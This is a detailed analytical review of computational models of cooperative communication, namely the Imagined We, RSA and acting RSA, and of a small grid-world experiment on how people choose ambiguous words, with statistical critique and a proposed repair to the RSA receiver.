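The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all her options turns the values into probabilities. As before, the signal's expected utility depends on the actions *a* that are likely to follow:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(s, g^*)] = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, U(a, g^*)$$

Here $U(a, g^*)$ is the cost of the action plus the reward if it reaches the true target. To predict the action, the signaler considers each goal *g* that the pair might adopt after the signal, and what a rational pair would do to reach it:

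$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\, P(a \mid g)$$

This equation assumes that a signal affects actions only by changing the shared mind. The final equation gives the probability of each shared goal by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid s) \propto P(s \mid g)\, P(g)$$

At the simplest level, $P(s \mid g)$ reflects only whether the signal is true of the goal. The signaler predicts the receiver's response from what they both know, then uses her private knowledge of the target to judge how good that response would be.

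Distances affect the inference through $P(a \mid g)$, the joint planning term. Suppose the signaler says "circle", the barrier is beside the receiver and β is 1. The truth check gives the red and purple circles a probability of 0.5 each. If the goal is the red circle, the joint utility is 4 when the receiver walks and −4 when the signaler does, so a softmax planner sends the receiver with probability 0.9997. If the goal is the purple circle, the joint utility is −2 when the receiver walks and 4 when the signaler does, so the probability of sending the receiver is 0.0025.

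The published equations leave the next step implicit. Since the signaler has spoken instead of walking, the receiver can compare only the plans in which he walks. Dividing 0.9997 by the sum of 0.9997 and 0.0025 gives the red circle a probability of 0.998. Stacy and colleagues describe the result in words, as dividing the grid into the areas each agent is responsible for.

The softmax version also makes responsibility a matter of degree. Without a barrier, both agents are 4 steps from the purple circle, and the planner would send each with probability 0.5. The receiver then assigns a probability of two-thirds to the red circle and one-third to the purple circle. "Circle" is still the better word, but its advantage is smaller.

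Later work used the framework outside two-person signaling. In *Simplifying Group Communication*, Potter, Gao and Stacy extended it to larger groups, whose members have to infer both what a signal means and who should act on it. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* compared the Imagined We with people in a multi-player hunting game. Both maintained high team performance, unlike agents that had learned to cooperate by sharing rewards. This result supports joint planning as a model of how teams settle on a goal, but it does not show how people choose words.

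### Acting RSA and the joint-utility-only model

Stacy and colleagues compared the Imagined We with two simpler models. One is acting RSA, which gives the RSA signaler the option of walking to an item and makes her count the receiver's steps when she considers a word:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(s, g^*)] = \sum_{x} P_L(x \mid s)\, U(a_R = x,\, g^*)$$

The sum runs over the items, $P_L(x \mid s)$ is the receiver's belief that the signal means item *x*, and $a_R = x$ means that he walks to *x*. The formula resembles the one in the Imagined We but differs in $P_L$, because the acting RSA receiver interprets the word by pragmatic reasoning alone. On the four-item layout, he gives the red circle and the purple circle equal probability after "circle", wherever the barrier stands. The signaler knows that a misunderstanding would send the receiver on the long walk around the barrier, so acting RSA favors "red"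 in the case where joint utility favors "circle".

A pragmatic receiver could exclude the purple circle if he treated walking as one of the signaler's alternatives. He would infer that she does not want it, since she could have walked there in 4 steps. This inference would still require joint utility. Speaking takes no steps, so a signaler who counted only her own steps would ask for even a nearby item whenever she expected the receiver to understand. He can infer something about distance from her request only if she also cares how far he walks.

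The other rival model uses joint utility without pragmatic reasoning. Its agents assign responsibility in the same way, and its receiver considers only the items he is responsible for. Its signaler decides whether to walk, speak or quit, but if she speaks, she picks at random among the words that are true of the target. With the barrier beside the receiver, she says "red" as often as "circle". The receiver always understands "circle" but has to guess after "red", so the pair reaches the red circle three-quarters of the time. With the barrier beside the signaler, they reach it half the time.

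This is a weak form of the joint-utility account, because its signaler works out a division of labor but ignores how the receiver will use it. The Imagined We signaler takes that use into account, so the winning model combines joint utility with reasoning about the effect of words.

### Simulations with more ambiguous items

The simulations used three colors and three shapes. The payoffs were the same as in the four-item layout, but the signaler could also quit for a utility of 0. Stacy and colleagues measured the pair's utility as a share of the most a central controller could earn if it knew the target and directed both agents. They compared the models only on trials where asking for help was worthwhile, meaning that this controller would send the receiver to the target and earn more than zero.

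The first simulation varied the number of items from two to nine, with 2,000 trials per model and the barrier near the receiver. With nine items, the results were as follows:

| Model | Share of optimal utility | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined We | 71.5% | 64.6–78.4% |
| Joint utility only | 19.4% | 4.4–34.4% |
| Acting RSA | 3.7% | 0.5–6.8% |

The intervals for the two weaker models overlap, so their order is uncertain. The models also failed in different ways. The joint-utility-only signaler kept speaking, and the receiver misunderstood her more and more often. The acting RSA signaler increasingly chose not to speak, and with nine items the pair never communicated successfully.

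The payoffs help explain why she gave up. If no two of the nine items are alike, every word fits three of them. A receiver who guesses among three items, each 4 steps away, finds the target a third of the time, so the word has an expected utility of 8/3 − 4, or about −1.3, which is worse than quitting. If the reward were 16 instead of 8, the word's expected utility would be about +1.3 and she would prefer to speak, although the receiver would still go to the wrong item two times out of three. The 3.7% therefore depends partly on the size of the reward. The Imagined We receiver has better odds because he can often rule out some of the three items.

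The second simulation tested whether deeper reasoning could make up for the lack of joint utility. It used six items throughout and ran 500 trials for each combination of reasoning levels. A level-0 receiver is a literal listener, and a level-1 signaler chooses her signal with him in mind. In the Imagined We, the level-0 receiver also takes responsibility into account, and deeper levels model the shared mind rather than the other agent.

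| Pair | Barrier near the receiver | Barrier near the signaler |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined We, shallowest (level-1 signaler, level-0 receiver) | 77.7% | 64.0% |
| Acting RSA, deepest (level-2 signaler, level-2 receiver) | 50.0% | 44.5% |

The shallowest Imagined We pair did better than the deepest acting RSA pair in both settings. Deeper recursion still helped the Imagined We pairs. From the shallowest pair to the deepest, average performance improved by 19.3% with the barrier near the receiver and by 25.4% with it near the signaler. The larger gain came where joint utility excluded fewer items.

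Moving the barrier changed the performance of every Imagined We pair but had no significant effect on acting RSA. The results clearly show that the Imagined We did better with the barrier near the receiver, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. The four-item layout has the same pattern, since a barrier near the signaler leaves the receiver more items to consider.

Stacy and colleagues suggest that everyday communication may be quick because a simple comparison of costs replaces much of the recursive reasoning. The simulations show that this could work, but they contain no human data. The researchers designed a game in which distances are informative and gave only some of the models a receiver that uses them, so those receivers' advantage is unsurprising. People might not use the same information. Stacy and colleagues therefore made their conclusion about everyday language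 conditional on future behavioral results.

### When the partners reason at different depths

In both models, a level-2 signaler with a level-0 receiver was the worst combination wherever the barrier stood, because the signaler relied on inferences that the receiver did not make.

In the four-item layout, suppose the barrier is beside the receiver, the target is now the red square, and the signaler is 6 steps from it. A level-2 signaler expects the receiver to infer that "red" means the red square, because she would have said "circle" for the red circle. At a rationality parameter of 4, she is almost certain that he will understand, so she expects a utility of nearly 4 from saying "red" and says it. But a level-0 receiver chooses between the two red items at random, which gives the pair an average utility of 0. A level-1 signaler would expect him to guess, so she would walk to the red square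 herself, for a utility of 2. The speakers in Degen and Franke's complex game behaved more like level-1 signalers.

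## The grid-world experiment on human signal choice

The simulations by Stacy and colleagues don't show whether people use joint utility when they choose a word. Yun and colleagues tested this by having students act as the signaler on a grid much like the four-item layout and recording which word they sent as the barrier moved. In one of the two main kinds of trial, the barrier's position affected their choice. Yun and colleagues take this as evidence that people use joint utility to resolve ambiguity, but simpler habits could produce the same effect.

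The study is small. Yun and colleagues presented it as a poster at a 2021 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

### The game

The participants were 28 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part online for course credit and a bonus of up to $5.25. All of them played the signaler. On each trial, they saw a grid with five items in three possible colors and three possible shapes, and they knew which item was the target. They could walk to it themselves by pressing a "do" button, or press a button that sent the receiver one feature, such as "circle". They could send one signal per trial, without a penalty.

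The bonus was $0.40 if either agent reached the target, minus $0.05 for each step, so the reward was worth eight steps, as in the four-item layout. The participant gained $0.20 if the receiver reached the target in four steps, but lost $0.20 if the receiver walked four steps to a wrong item.

The receiver was a computer program, although the instructions described it as intelligent and motivated to help. It waited a random time before moving, so that it seemed to be thinking. The paper doesn't give the rule it used to interpret a word. Twenty of the 21 participants in the final sample rated its performance as good or excellent.

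The receiver's steps evidently reduced the participant's bonus as much as her own did. Some control trials depended on her being able to earn more by walking than by sending a free signal that fitted only the target, which would otherwise have been impossible. A participant who cared only about her own money therefore had the same incentives as one who cared about the pair. So the experiment can't show whether people care about a partner's effort, only whether they expect effort to affect how the partner interprets a word.

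### What made a signal "optimal"

The experiment used six layouts for each of three conditions (Simple, Difficult and control). Each participant saw every layout twice, once with the barrier near the receiver and once with it near the signaler, making 36 trials in random order. In the Simple and Difficult layouts, the target was always near the receiver, so the pair could earn the most only if the participant sent a signal.

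A Simple trial adds one item to the four-item layout but works the same way. Each of the target's features also fits one other item. In the paper's example, the critical item is again a purple circle, so "circle" is the optimal signal when the barrier is near the receiver.

In a Difficult trial, each of the target's features fits three of the five items. If the target is a red square, the others could be a red circle, a red triangle, a green square and a purple square. Each of those four has a feature that no other item shares, so a signaler who meant the red circle could say "circle". A receiver who reasons about words can therefore work out that "red" or "square" probably means the red square.

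Moving the barrier toward the receiver takes one of the other squares out of consideration. "Square" then fits two of the remaining items and "red" still fits three, which makes "square" the optimal signal. (The paper says that the excluded item in its example is a purple circle, but this must be a slip, because excluding a circle could not make "square" any clearer.)

| Condition | Barrier near the receiver | Barrier near the signaler |
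|---|---|---|
| Simple | Optimal word fits one of the receiver's items, the other word fits two | Both words fit two |
| Difficult | Optimal word fits two of the receiver's items, the other word fits three | Both words fit three |
| Control | One word fits only the target, but walking pays more | One word fits only the target, and sending it pays more |

Yun and colleagues still labeled the same word "optimal" when the barrier was near the signaler, although joint utility gives it no advantage there. The share of optimal signals in that position therefore measures how often people chose the word, not how often they chose correctly.

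### What the students did

| Trials | Measure | Barrier near the receiver | Barrier near the signaler | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Sent the optimal signal | 91.4% | 77.1% | 0.0045 |
| Simple | Mean decision time (seconds) | 4.85 | 7.01 | below 0.000001 |
| Difficult | Sent the optimal signal | 65.4% | 62.6% | 0.67 |
| Difficult | Mean decision time (seconds) | 6.94 | 8.15 | 0.012 |

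The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the barrier had no effect. In Simple trials, students sent the optimal signal more often when the barrier was near the receiver, whereas the RSA simulation of the same task sent it less often. In Difficult trials, the barrier had no detectable effect on which word students chose. In both types of trial, students decided faster when the barrier was near the receiver.

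These figures exclude 7 of the 28 students. Four failed to choose the option with the higher payoff in more than a quarter of the control trials, and two of those four also said they had not taken the task seriously. Another student said the same, one failed the instruction quiz more than twice, and one did not finish. Yun and colleagues set these criteria in advance, and screening out inattentive people is reasonable. But half of the control trials reward people for noticing that the barrier has made walking the better option, so the screen also favors people who respond to the barrier.

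Yun and colleagues also removed 56 pairs of trials in which at least one decision time was more than three standard deviations from the average for its condition and barrier position. That is about 15% of all pairs, a surprisingly large share for a three-standard-deviation cutoff. Removing 56 pairs should leave 644 trials, but the paper reports 650.

### The argument for joint utility

Yun and colleagues propose that the students first narrowed the items to those the receiver was responsible for, then looked for a word that fitted only the target among them. They argue against the simpler explanation that the students considered only the receiver's individual utility. The barrier never changed the receiver's path to the target, so under that explanation, moving it would not have affected the students' choice.

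This overlooks that the receiver doesn't know which item is the target. His path to the other matching items therefore matters too, and the barrier did change his path to the critical item. Suppose he cares only about his own steps and goes to the nearest item that fits the word. In the four-item layout, with the barrier beside him, the red circle is 4 steps away and the purple circle is 10, so he goes to the red circle when he hears "circle". With the barrier beside the signaler, both circles are 4 steps away and he has to guess. When he hears "red", he has to guess between two equally distant items in either case.

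These predictions match those of joint utility for both words and both barrier positions. A student who expected the receiver to take the shortest walk would change her word as the students did, without having to assign responsibility or consider her own distance from the critical item.

Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the signaler's distances but not the receiver's. If the purple circle stayed 4 steps from the receiver but was only 2 from the signaler, the signaler would be responsible for it under joint utility, and "circle" would become the better word. Under the nearest-item rule, the two words would remain tied. Yun and colleagues could not make this comparison because moving the barrier changed both agents' distances. Stacy and colleagues did compare the two rules in a study of receivers, and found that people chose the jointly efficient item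 56% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance.

The decision times don't show which explanation is right either. Yun and colleagues read the faster decisions as a sign that joint utility makes the task easier, and that may be right. But the times could also fit any other rule that favors one word when the barrier is near the receiver and leaves a tie when it is near the signaler, because people would have to break the tie. In Difficult trials, students decided 1.2 seconds faster when the barrier was near the receiver, so they did respond to the barrier there, even though their choice of word hardly changed.

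### A preference that joint utility does not explain

When the barrier is near the signaler, a student has no reason under joint utility to prefer either word in a Simple trial, so she should send the optimal word at most half the time, and less if she sometimes walks instead. The students sent it 77.1% of the time, 27 percentage points above one half. That excess is almost twice the 14-point effect of the barrier. In Difficult trials, where the two words are again equally ambiguous, they sent the optimal word 62.6% of the time.

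Something else therefore drew students toward the optimal word, possibly a preference for nouns. The optimal word is a shape in both of the paper's examples, and people in Stevens's study named an object's shape two-thirds of the time when limited to one word. If most of the layouts were like the examples, this preference would raise the share of optimal signals wherever the barrier was. Yun and colleagues don't report whether the optimal word was a color as often as a shape.

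Distance is another possible explanation. The critical item lay between the two barrier positions, while the other relevant items were near the receiver. He may have had to walk farther to the critical item than to the target, even without a detour. If so, a receiver who goes to the nearest match would understand the optimal word in both barrier positions, and a student who expected this would favor that word in both. The nearest-item rule would then explain the data better than joint utility, but testing it would require the distances in each layout.

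A third possibility, more favorable to Yun and colleagues, is that repetition hid part of a real effect. Students saw each layout twice, so someone who had worked out that "circle" was best with the barrier near the receiver may have reused it when the same items came up again, which would raise the baseline.

The practice trials could have had a similar influence. Each student completed ten, and after each a box showed whether a different choice would have earned more. Yun and colleagues don't say how they calculated the better choice when both words were ambiguous. If the calculation assumed a receiver who excludes the signaler's items, the feedback would have taught students the strategy the experiment was meant to detect.

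Feedback of this kind stopped when the main trials began, and performance stayed level from then on. The students may still have learned during practice. During the main trials, they also still saw where the receiver went after each signal and what they earned, so they could keep checking how he interpreted words.

### What a fitted model would have to match

Yun and colleagues compared the students' choices only with RSA's predictions. They left a model based on joint utility for future research, although Stacy and colleagues had published the equations for one, the Imagined We, earlier the same year. Without such a model, the paper can show that the shift went in the direction joint utility predicts, but not that it was the predicted size.

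The four-item layout gives a rough idea of what fitting the model would show. With a rationality parameter of 1, moving the barrier from the signaler to the receiver raises the predicted share of "circle" from about 50% to 98%, more than three times the observed shift.

A better comparison allows for a constant preference for the optimal word. Under softmax choice, such a preference multiplies the odds of sending the word by the same factor in both barrier positions, so it cancels when one compares the two. The students' odds of sending the optimal word were 3.4 to 1 with the barrier near the signaler and 10.7 to 1 with it near the receiver, an increase by a factor of 3.2. In the four-item layout, moving the barrier raises the joint utility of "circle" from 0 to 4 and leaves the other options unchanged. The rationality parameter β that would produce the observed increase is

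$$\beta = \frac{\ln 3.2}{4} \approx 0.29$$

The simulations of the Imagined We used a value of 4. The estimate for the students uses distances from the invented layout, and occasional careless choices would also lower it. It still suggests that they were much less sensitive to joint utility than the simulated signalers. Money may have mattered less to the students than it does in the model, since only 57% said it motivated them to at least some extent.

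### How firm the statistics are

The p value of 0.0045 for the Simple trials matches the result of an ordinary chi-square test comparing 96 optimal signals out of 105 with 81 out of 105. The same test on 70 and 67 out of 107 gives the 0.67 for the Difficult trials. This test treats every trial as an independent observation, but the same 21 people made all 210 choices in the Simple trials.

Pairing each trial with the one that had the same items but the other barrier position would not change the conclusion by itself, because an exact test on the pairs would give a p value of about 0.014 at most, whatever the pattern within them. The larger problem is that one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

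The difference between the two barrier positions comes to 15 optimal signals. With about five pairs per person, three students who changed their word in every pair could account for the whole difference, even if the other 18 ignored the barrier. Fifteen students who each changed their word once would produce the same totals. A sign test, which counts people instead of trials, would give a p value of 0.25 in the first case and less than 0.001 in the second. The published percentages can't show which case is closer to the truth.

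A few people could plausibly have produced the effect. In the receiver study, Stacy and colleagues found that most people stuck to one strategy, but that the strategy differed from person to person. If signalers vary in the same way, the 91.4% may combine some students who used the barrier with others who would have said "circle" anyway. Yun and colleagues could settle this with the data they already have by fitting a model with a separate barrier effect for each student.

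### The missing effect in Difficult trials

Yun and colleagues suggest that the Difficult trials were too complicated. These trials had five items, while earlier experiments on pragmatic reasoning usually had three. Students also had to combine pragmatic reasoning with joint utility, which may be harder than using either alone. Their choices may also have depended on which items caught their attention first.

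The number of items can't be the whole explanation, because the Simple trials also had five. The difference was in how many items each word fitted. The idea that students needed both kinds of reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the design, in which pragmatic reasoning alone was supposed to make either word clear. A student who trusted the receiver to reason this way could send either word, wherever the barrier stood. The absence of a shift might then mean that she found the problem easy.

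The students also had less to gain from choosing well. Suppose all the receiver's items are equally far from him, and he considers only those items without reasoning about alternative words. In a Simple trial with the barrier near him, he reaches the target every time after the optimal word and half the time after the other, so with a $0.40 reward the optimal word is worth $0.20 more on average. In a Difficult trial, he reaches the target half the time after the optimal word and a third of the time after the other, so the advantage is about $0.07. If he also reasons about alternative words, and expects a signaler with a rationality parameter of 4, those chances rise to 93% and 87%, and the advantage falls below $0.03. Softmax choice predicts a smaller shift when there is less to gain, so an effect too small to detect would be unsurprising even if students used joint utility throughout.

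The data also do not show that the barrier mattered less in Difficult trials than in Simple ones, although its effect was significant only in Simple trials. Even if every trial counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect in Difficult trials runs from a 10-point decrease to a 16-point increase, which includes the 14-point increase from the Simple trials. A direct comparison of the two effects gives a p value of about 0.16, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

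### Later work from the same laboratory

The laboratory has not published a replication of this experiment or a later model fit. The publication list in Gao's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), updated in June of that year, includes no direct follow-up. It lists a paper, then under review, on the Imagined We as a model of cooperative communication.

*A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the laboratory, compares a different model of signal choice with human data. People and an AI agent helped each other avoid traps in a simulated navigation task. The model measures the value of information by how much it would improve the partner's decisions, and it accurately predicted which trap people chose to mention. This supports the general idea that people choose signals with a partner's actions in mind. But these participants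 were deciding which fact to share, while the students in the grid-world experiment already knew what they wanted to convey and had to choose between two ambiguous words for it.

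## Why the RSA model predicted the wrong signal

The RSA model that Yun and colleagues ran on the same task moved in the opposite direction from the students in Simple trials. With the barrier near the receiver, it stopped sending the optimal signal altogether:

| Trials | Barrier near the receiver | Barrier near the signaler |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0% | 17.5% |
| Difficult | 2.5% | 25.8% |

In Difficult trials, where the barrier had no detectable effect on the students, the model again chose the optimal signal less often when the barrier was near the receiver. Both drops are highly significant, but a modeler can make a simulation's p value arbitrarily small by running more trials, so the significance means little. The direction of the drops matters more, and a short calculation explains it.

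### What the model computes

The model is a form of acting RSA, so its signaler chooses by softmax between walking and sending a word:

$$P_S(a_S \mid g^*) \propto e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[U(a_S,\, g^*)]}$$

Here $g^*$ is the target, $a_S$ is one of her options and λ is the rationality parameter. She values a word as in the acting RSA of Stacy and colleagues, by averaging over the items that the receiver might walk to. His interpretation of a word *s* comes from Bayes' rule:

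$$P_R(g \mid s) \propto P_{lit}(s \mid g)\, P(g)$$

The term $P_{lit}(s \mid g)$ is 1 if the word is true of item *g* and 0 otherwise. Yun and colleagues tried whole-number values of λ from 1 to 10 and used 4 without explaining why. They describe λ as a measure of how rational the receiver seems, although in the equation it affects the signaler's choice.

They don't state the prior $P(g)$ either. It must have been flat, because they explain the results by noting that the receiver finds all matching items equally likely. With a flat prior, the last equation divides belief evenly among the items that the word fits, as the literal listener does. The model therefore has an RSA signaler but no pragmatic listener, since its receiver never considers what else the signaler could have said.

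### The failure on four items

In the four-item layout, suppose the target is the red circle and the barrier is beside the receiver. The signaler's options have these values:

| Option | What follows | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| "Circle" | Receiver walks 4 steps to the target (worth 4) or 10 steps to the purple circle (worth −10) | −3 |
| "Red" | Receiver walks 4 steps to the target (worth 4) or 4 steps to the red square (worth −4) | 0 |
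| Walk | Signaler takes 12 steps to the target | −4 |

When λ is 4, the signaler says "circle" about six times in a million. If the receiver ruled out the purple circle, "circle" would be worth 4 and she would almost always say it. With the barrier beside the signaler, both words are worth 0, so she has no reason to prefer either.

Changing the size of the reward or the value of λ can't reverse the result. Both words bring the receiver to the target half the time, so the reward cancels out of the comparison, and the gap of 3 is half of the 6-step detour. Softmax gives the better option the higher probability at any positive λ. Yun and colleagues give essentially the same explanation. All the target's features are equally ambiguous, so the words differ only in the length of the receiver's walk, which counts against the optimal one.

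With the barrier near the signaler, however, the layout predicts about 50% rather than 17.5%. One likely reason is that the critical item in the real layouts was slightly farther from the receiver than the other items, even without a detour. A single extra step to the purple circle would reduce the value of "circle" to −0.5 and its share to 12%. Alternatively, the simulated signaler may have walked in some of these trials.

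If distance is the reason, the simulation gives some support to the idea that distance also explains why the students preferred the optimal word when the barrier was near the signaler.

### Steps or dollars

The students earned money, so the model could have counted utility in dollars. At five cents a step, the three options in the table are worth −$0.15, $0 and −$0.20. With λ still at 4, the signaler would say "circle" about 27% of the time, compared with 41% when the barrier is near her.

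The published percentages correspond to 120 simulated trials in each condition and barrier position. A signaler who said "circle" 27% of the time would almost never go 120 trials without saying it. The reported 0% therefore suggests that the model's utilities were measured in steps, as in Stacy and colleagues' simulations. The choice of units explains why the prediction was so extreme, but the prediction would have moved in the wrong direction with dollars too.

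### Why the model sent false signals in Difficult trials

In the earlier example of a Difficult trial, the target is a red square, and each of its features fits three of the five items. Suppose the purple square is the critical item and is 10 steps from the receiver, while every other item is 4 steps away. If the receiver guesses among the matching items, "red" is worth −1.3 and "square" is worth −3.3.

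Neither true word is a good choice, and the model sometimes favored a false one. "Green" fits only the green square. If that square were one step from the receiver, saying "green" would send him to the wrong item for certain, but the loss would be only 1, less than either true word would bring. The students' task had no option to quit, so a false word could be a way to give up with a small loss. Yun and colleagues use this to explain why the model chose to walk or sent such "irrational" signals more often in Difficult trials.

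The basic RSA speaker never uses a false word, because its utility for her is minus infinity. She may use one if its utility instead depends on the action it leads to. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, studied a speaker whose utility has the same form as in the grid-world model. In their simulation, the listener chose among three objects whose colors and shapes had different values, and the speaker could tell him the value of one feature. A speaker who cared only about accurate beliefs always told the truth, while one who cared about the listener's reward did so 36% of the time, usually exaggerating in ways that improved his choice. His average reward rose from 0.54 to 1.28. But on the grid, a false word never improves the receiver's choice and only limits the loss.

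Adding the missing layer of pragmatic reasoning to the receiver would solve most of the problem. If he expects the signaler to choose informative words with a rationality parameter of 4, he assigns the red square a probability of 95% after either "red" or "square". Both words are then worth about 3.5, so she no longer has reason to lie or give up.

Yun and colleagues planned to test whether more layers would let the model solve the Difficult trials, and this calculation suggests that they would. But the model would still favor the wrong signal. With the barrier near the receiver, the small remaining chance of a 10-step walk makes "square" slightly worse than "red", so the signaler says "square" 36% of the time. Extra layers of reasoning about words would still change nothing in Simple trials.

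### A receiver who considers that she could have walked

If the receiver treats walking as one of the signaler's alternatives, the RSA model predicts the right signal in Simple trials. This derivation is new, since neither Yun and colleagues nor Stacy and colleagues gave an RSA receiver this information.

Start with a receiver who guesses among the matching items, and work out what a signaler facing him would do for each of the two circles. The barrier is beside the receiver:

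| If the target were | "Circle" | Her other true word | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | −3 | 0 ("red") | −4 |
| Purple circle | −3 | −3 ("purple") | 4 |

"Circle" is worth −3 in both rows, but the signaler's alternatives differ. If she wanted the purple circle, she would walk 4 steps and collect it herself. She would not have that option if she wanted the red circle, and would usually say "red" but might occasionally say "circle".

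The receiver then reasons about this signaler. She is unlikely to say "circle" whichever item she wants, but Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. With λ at 4, she is about nine million times as likely to say it if she wants the red circle. Even with λ at 1, he is 98% sure that she does. He has excluded the purple circle by considering why she spoke, without assigning responsibility for anything.

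A signaler who expects this receiver assigns "circle" a value of 4. The value of "red" depends on her distance from the red square. If that distance is 12 steps, the same as her distance from the red circle, the receiver gives the red circle a probability of two-thirds after hearing "red", and the word has a value of 1.3. So she says "circle" almost every time, which is also the best choice under joint utility. After one more round of reasoning, the receiver takes "red" to mean the red square.

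When the barrier is beside the signaler, she needs 10 steps to reach the purple circle and would rather ask for it. The receiver then learns nothing useful from her decision not to walk, and the two words are tied again. The repaired model therefore predicts a shift toward "circle" when the barrier moves to the receiver, and the students' choices shifted in that direction.

This account doesn't always match joint utility. If the red square were only 6 steps from the signaler, she would walk to it rather than signal to a receiver who guesses, since walking would be worth 2 and either word would be worth 0. The receiver would then exclude the red square as well, and "red" would be as clear as "circle". Under joint utility, the receiver would still consider the red square because he is closer to it. The two accounts agree when the receiver's items are far from the signaler, as they seem to have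 been in the experiment.

The repaired model also predicts that the barrier will not affect the signaler's choice in Difficult trials. The receiver now excludes the purple square because the signaler could have walked to it, and the other wrong items because she had clear words for them. Either word that is true of the target therefore identifies it almost perfectly, wherever the barrier stands.

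Yun and colleagues found a shift in Simple trials and none in Difficult ones. This only weakly supports the repair, because the experiment was too small to rule out a shift in Difficult trials, and joint utility combined with reasoning about words predicts little shift there too. With λ at 4, the repaired model also predicts a far larger shift in Simple trials than the students showed.

### Whether the fault lies with RSA

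The repair doesn't change the signaler's utility. Yun and colleagues say that they added "individual utility" to RSA, but their signaler subtracts her own steps when she walks and the receiver's steps when he walks. Only one of them walks on any trial, so her utility is effectively joint: the pair's reward minus the steps either of them takes. The receiver in the model doesn't know that she takes his steps into account.

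The repair also fits within the RSA framework. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), the pragmatic listener differs from the literal one by reasoning about the process that produced the utterance, namely the speaker. If the speaker can walk, the listener's model of the speaker should include that ability. Sikos and colleagues likewise treat the inference about the two fish dishes, which depends on what the guest could reach herself, as an ordinary case of pragmatic reasoning.

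Changing the prior could also fix the model. The signaler prefers "circle" to "red" once the receiver thinks the red circle is more than two and a half times as likely as the purple one, so a moderately uneven prior would be enough. Frank and Goodman's salience task might well have produced such a prior, because people rating the items on a grid would know that the signaler had chosen to speak and could already discount items beside her.

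Changing the prior is the less satisfying fix, because the modeler would have to measure it again whenever the barrier moved, and the model would not explain why the prior had changed. If the modeler instead treats walking as an alternative, the change follows from the distances.

The failure is therefore specific to this version of the model. Yun and colleagues showed that a signaler who considers the effort of walking, paired with a receiver who ignores it, behaves unlike people. This doesn't rule out pragmatic reasoning in people. But it also gives RSA little support, because the framework can produce either result, depending on the alternatives and prior that the modeler supplies. A fair comparison would fix the alternatives and prior in advance and fit the repaired model and the Imagined We to the same choices. The 2021 simulations don't provide one, because their acting RSA receiver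 also ignored the effort of walking.

### Published models that combine words and actions

The idea behind the repair was already in print when Yun and colleagues ran their experiment. The closest precedent is a model from the RSA tradition, presented in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018). In the paper's experiment, pairs of online workers tried to find a goal object defined by a letter and a digit, such as B2. One player could see only the letters on the objects and the other only the digits. The players took turns, and on each turn could send one or two words or end the game by clicking on an object.

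In the paper's opening example, the first player says "square" because the square has the right letter. When her partner answers "circle", she infers that the square must have the wrong digit, since otherwise he would have clicked on it. The same reasoning supports the inference that the signaler doesn't want the purple circle, since otherwise she would have walked to it.

Khani and colleagues' model makes this inference by treating words and clicks as options in one set. They fitted it to 1,259 games, and it predicted people's moves better than a model that always conveys as much information as possible, and better than versions of itself without pragmatic reasoning or without planning. This is evidence that people interpret words in light of what a partner could have done instead. But clicking any object took the same effort, so the experiment can't show whether people compare distances.

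Other models derive pragmatic inference from joint utility instead of treating the two as competing explanations. *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs* (Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky, 2013) simulates agents that share a utility function and choose words and movements together. In one simulation, the speaker refers to one of three faces: the first with only a mustache, the second with a mustache and glasses, and the third with glasses and a hat. "Glasses" is true of two faces, but a listener who models the speaker's choices takes it to mean the second, because "hat" would have identified the third. The agents reached this interpretation by reasoning about each other to maximize their joint utility, without having it programmed in.

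In *How to Do Things with Words*, Gmytrasiewicz (2020) drops the assumption that agents cooperate. Agents plan messages and physical actions by the same method, and a listener interprets a message by modeling the speaker as a rational agent, as in RSA. Gmytrasiewicz argues that analyzing messages alone is incomplete because it leaves out the sender's motives. The receiver in the grid-world model has this limitation, since he considers the word but not what the signaler stood to gain by sending it.

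More recent work gives the prior a similar role. In *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a listener looks for the message that best balances how naturally the words express it with how likely this partner is to have meant it. "Circle" describes both circles equally well, so the choice would depend on which one the signaler more likely meant. If the listener takes the signaler's position into account, the purple circle would be less likely. *Planning Ahead with RSA*, by Das, Duff and colleagues, extends the speaker's side of RSA by having an assistant choose its signals based on a projection of what its user will be aware of at later moments.

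### How much reasoning each account needs

A defender of joint utility can accept the repair and still object that it requires more reasoning than necessary. To exclude the purple circle, a receiver who uses joint utility compares two distances, 10 steps and 4. The repaired RSA receiver must work out what the signaler would do for each possible target, given how she expects him to react, and then infer the target from her word. The signaler must predict that he will do all this.

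A computer can easily do either calculation on a grid of four items, but richer tasks can require too much computation to be practical. Vogel and colleagues note that the number of possibilities grows quickly when an agent tracks even one level of a partner's beliefs, and they had to use an approximation. The general problem, in which partners with different information plan a series of actions, is NEXP-complete, meaning that its worst cases take exponential time or more. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, point out that the problem falls into an easier, though still hard, class if the partners share everything they do and observe. This suggests why partners might prefer to plan from common ground when they can, but it doesn't directly favor the Imagined We over RSA, because the signaler on the grid can share what she knows only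 through an ambiguous word.

For people, the depth of reasoning is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of calculations. The repaired signaler has to anticipate a receiver who reasons about her choices. Speakers in Degen and Franke's complex game had to do the same with words, and they split almost evenly between the better word and the worse one. If the students were no better at it, they must have chosen "circle" with fewer steps of reasoning. But "she would have got it herself" may be easier to think than "she would have used another word". The 21-month-olds who heard an ambiguous request were sensitive to what the adult could reach, and they probably didn't use several layers of recursion.

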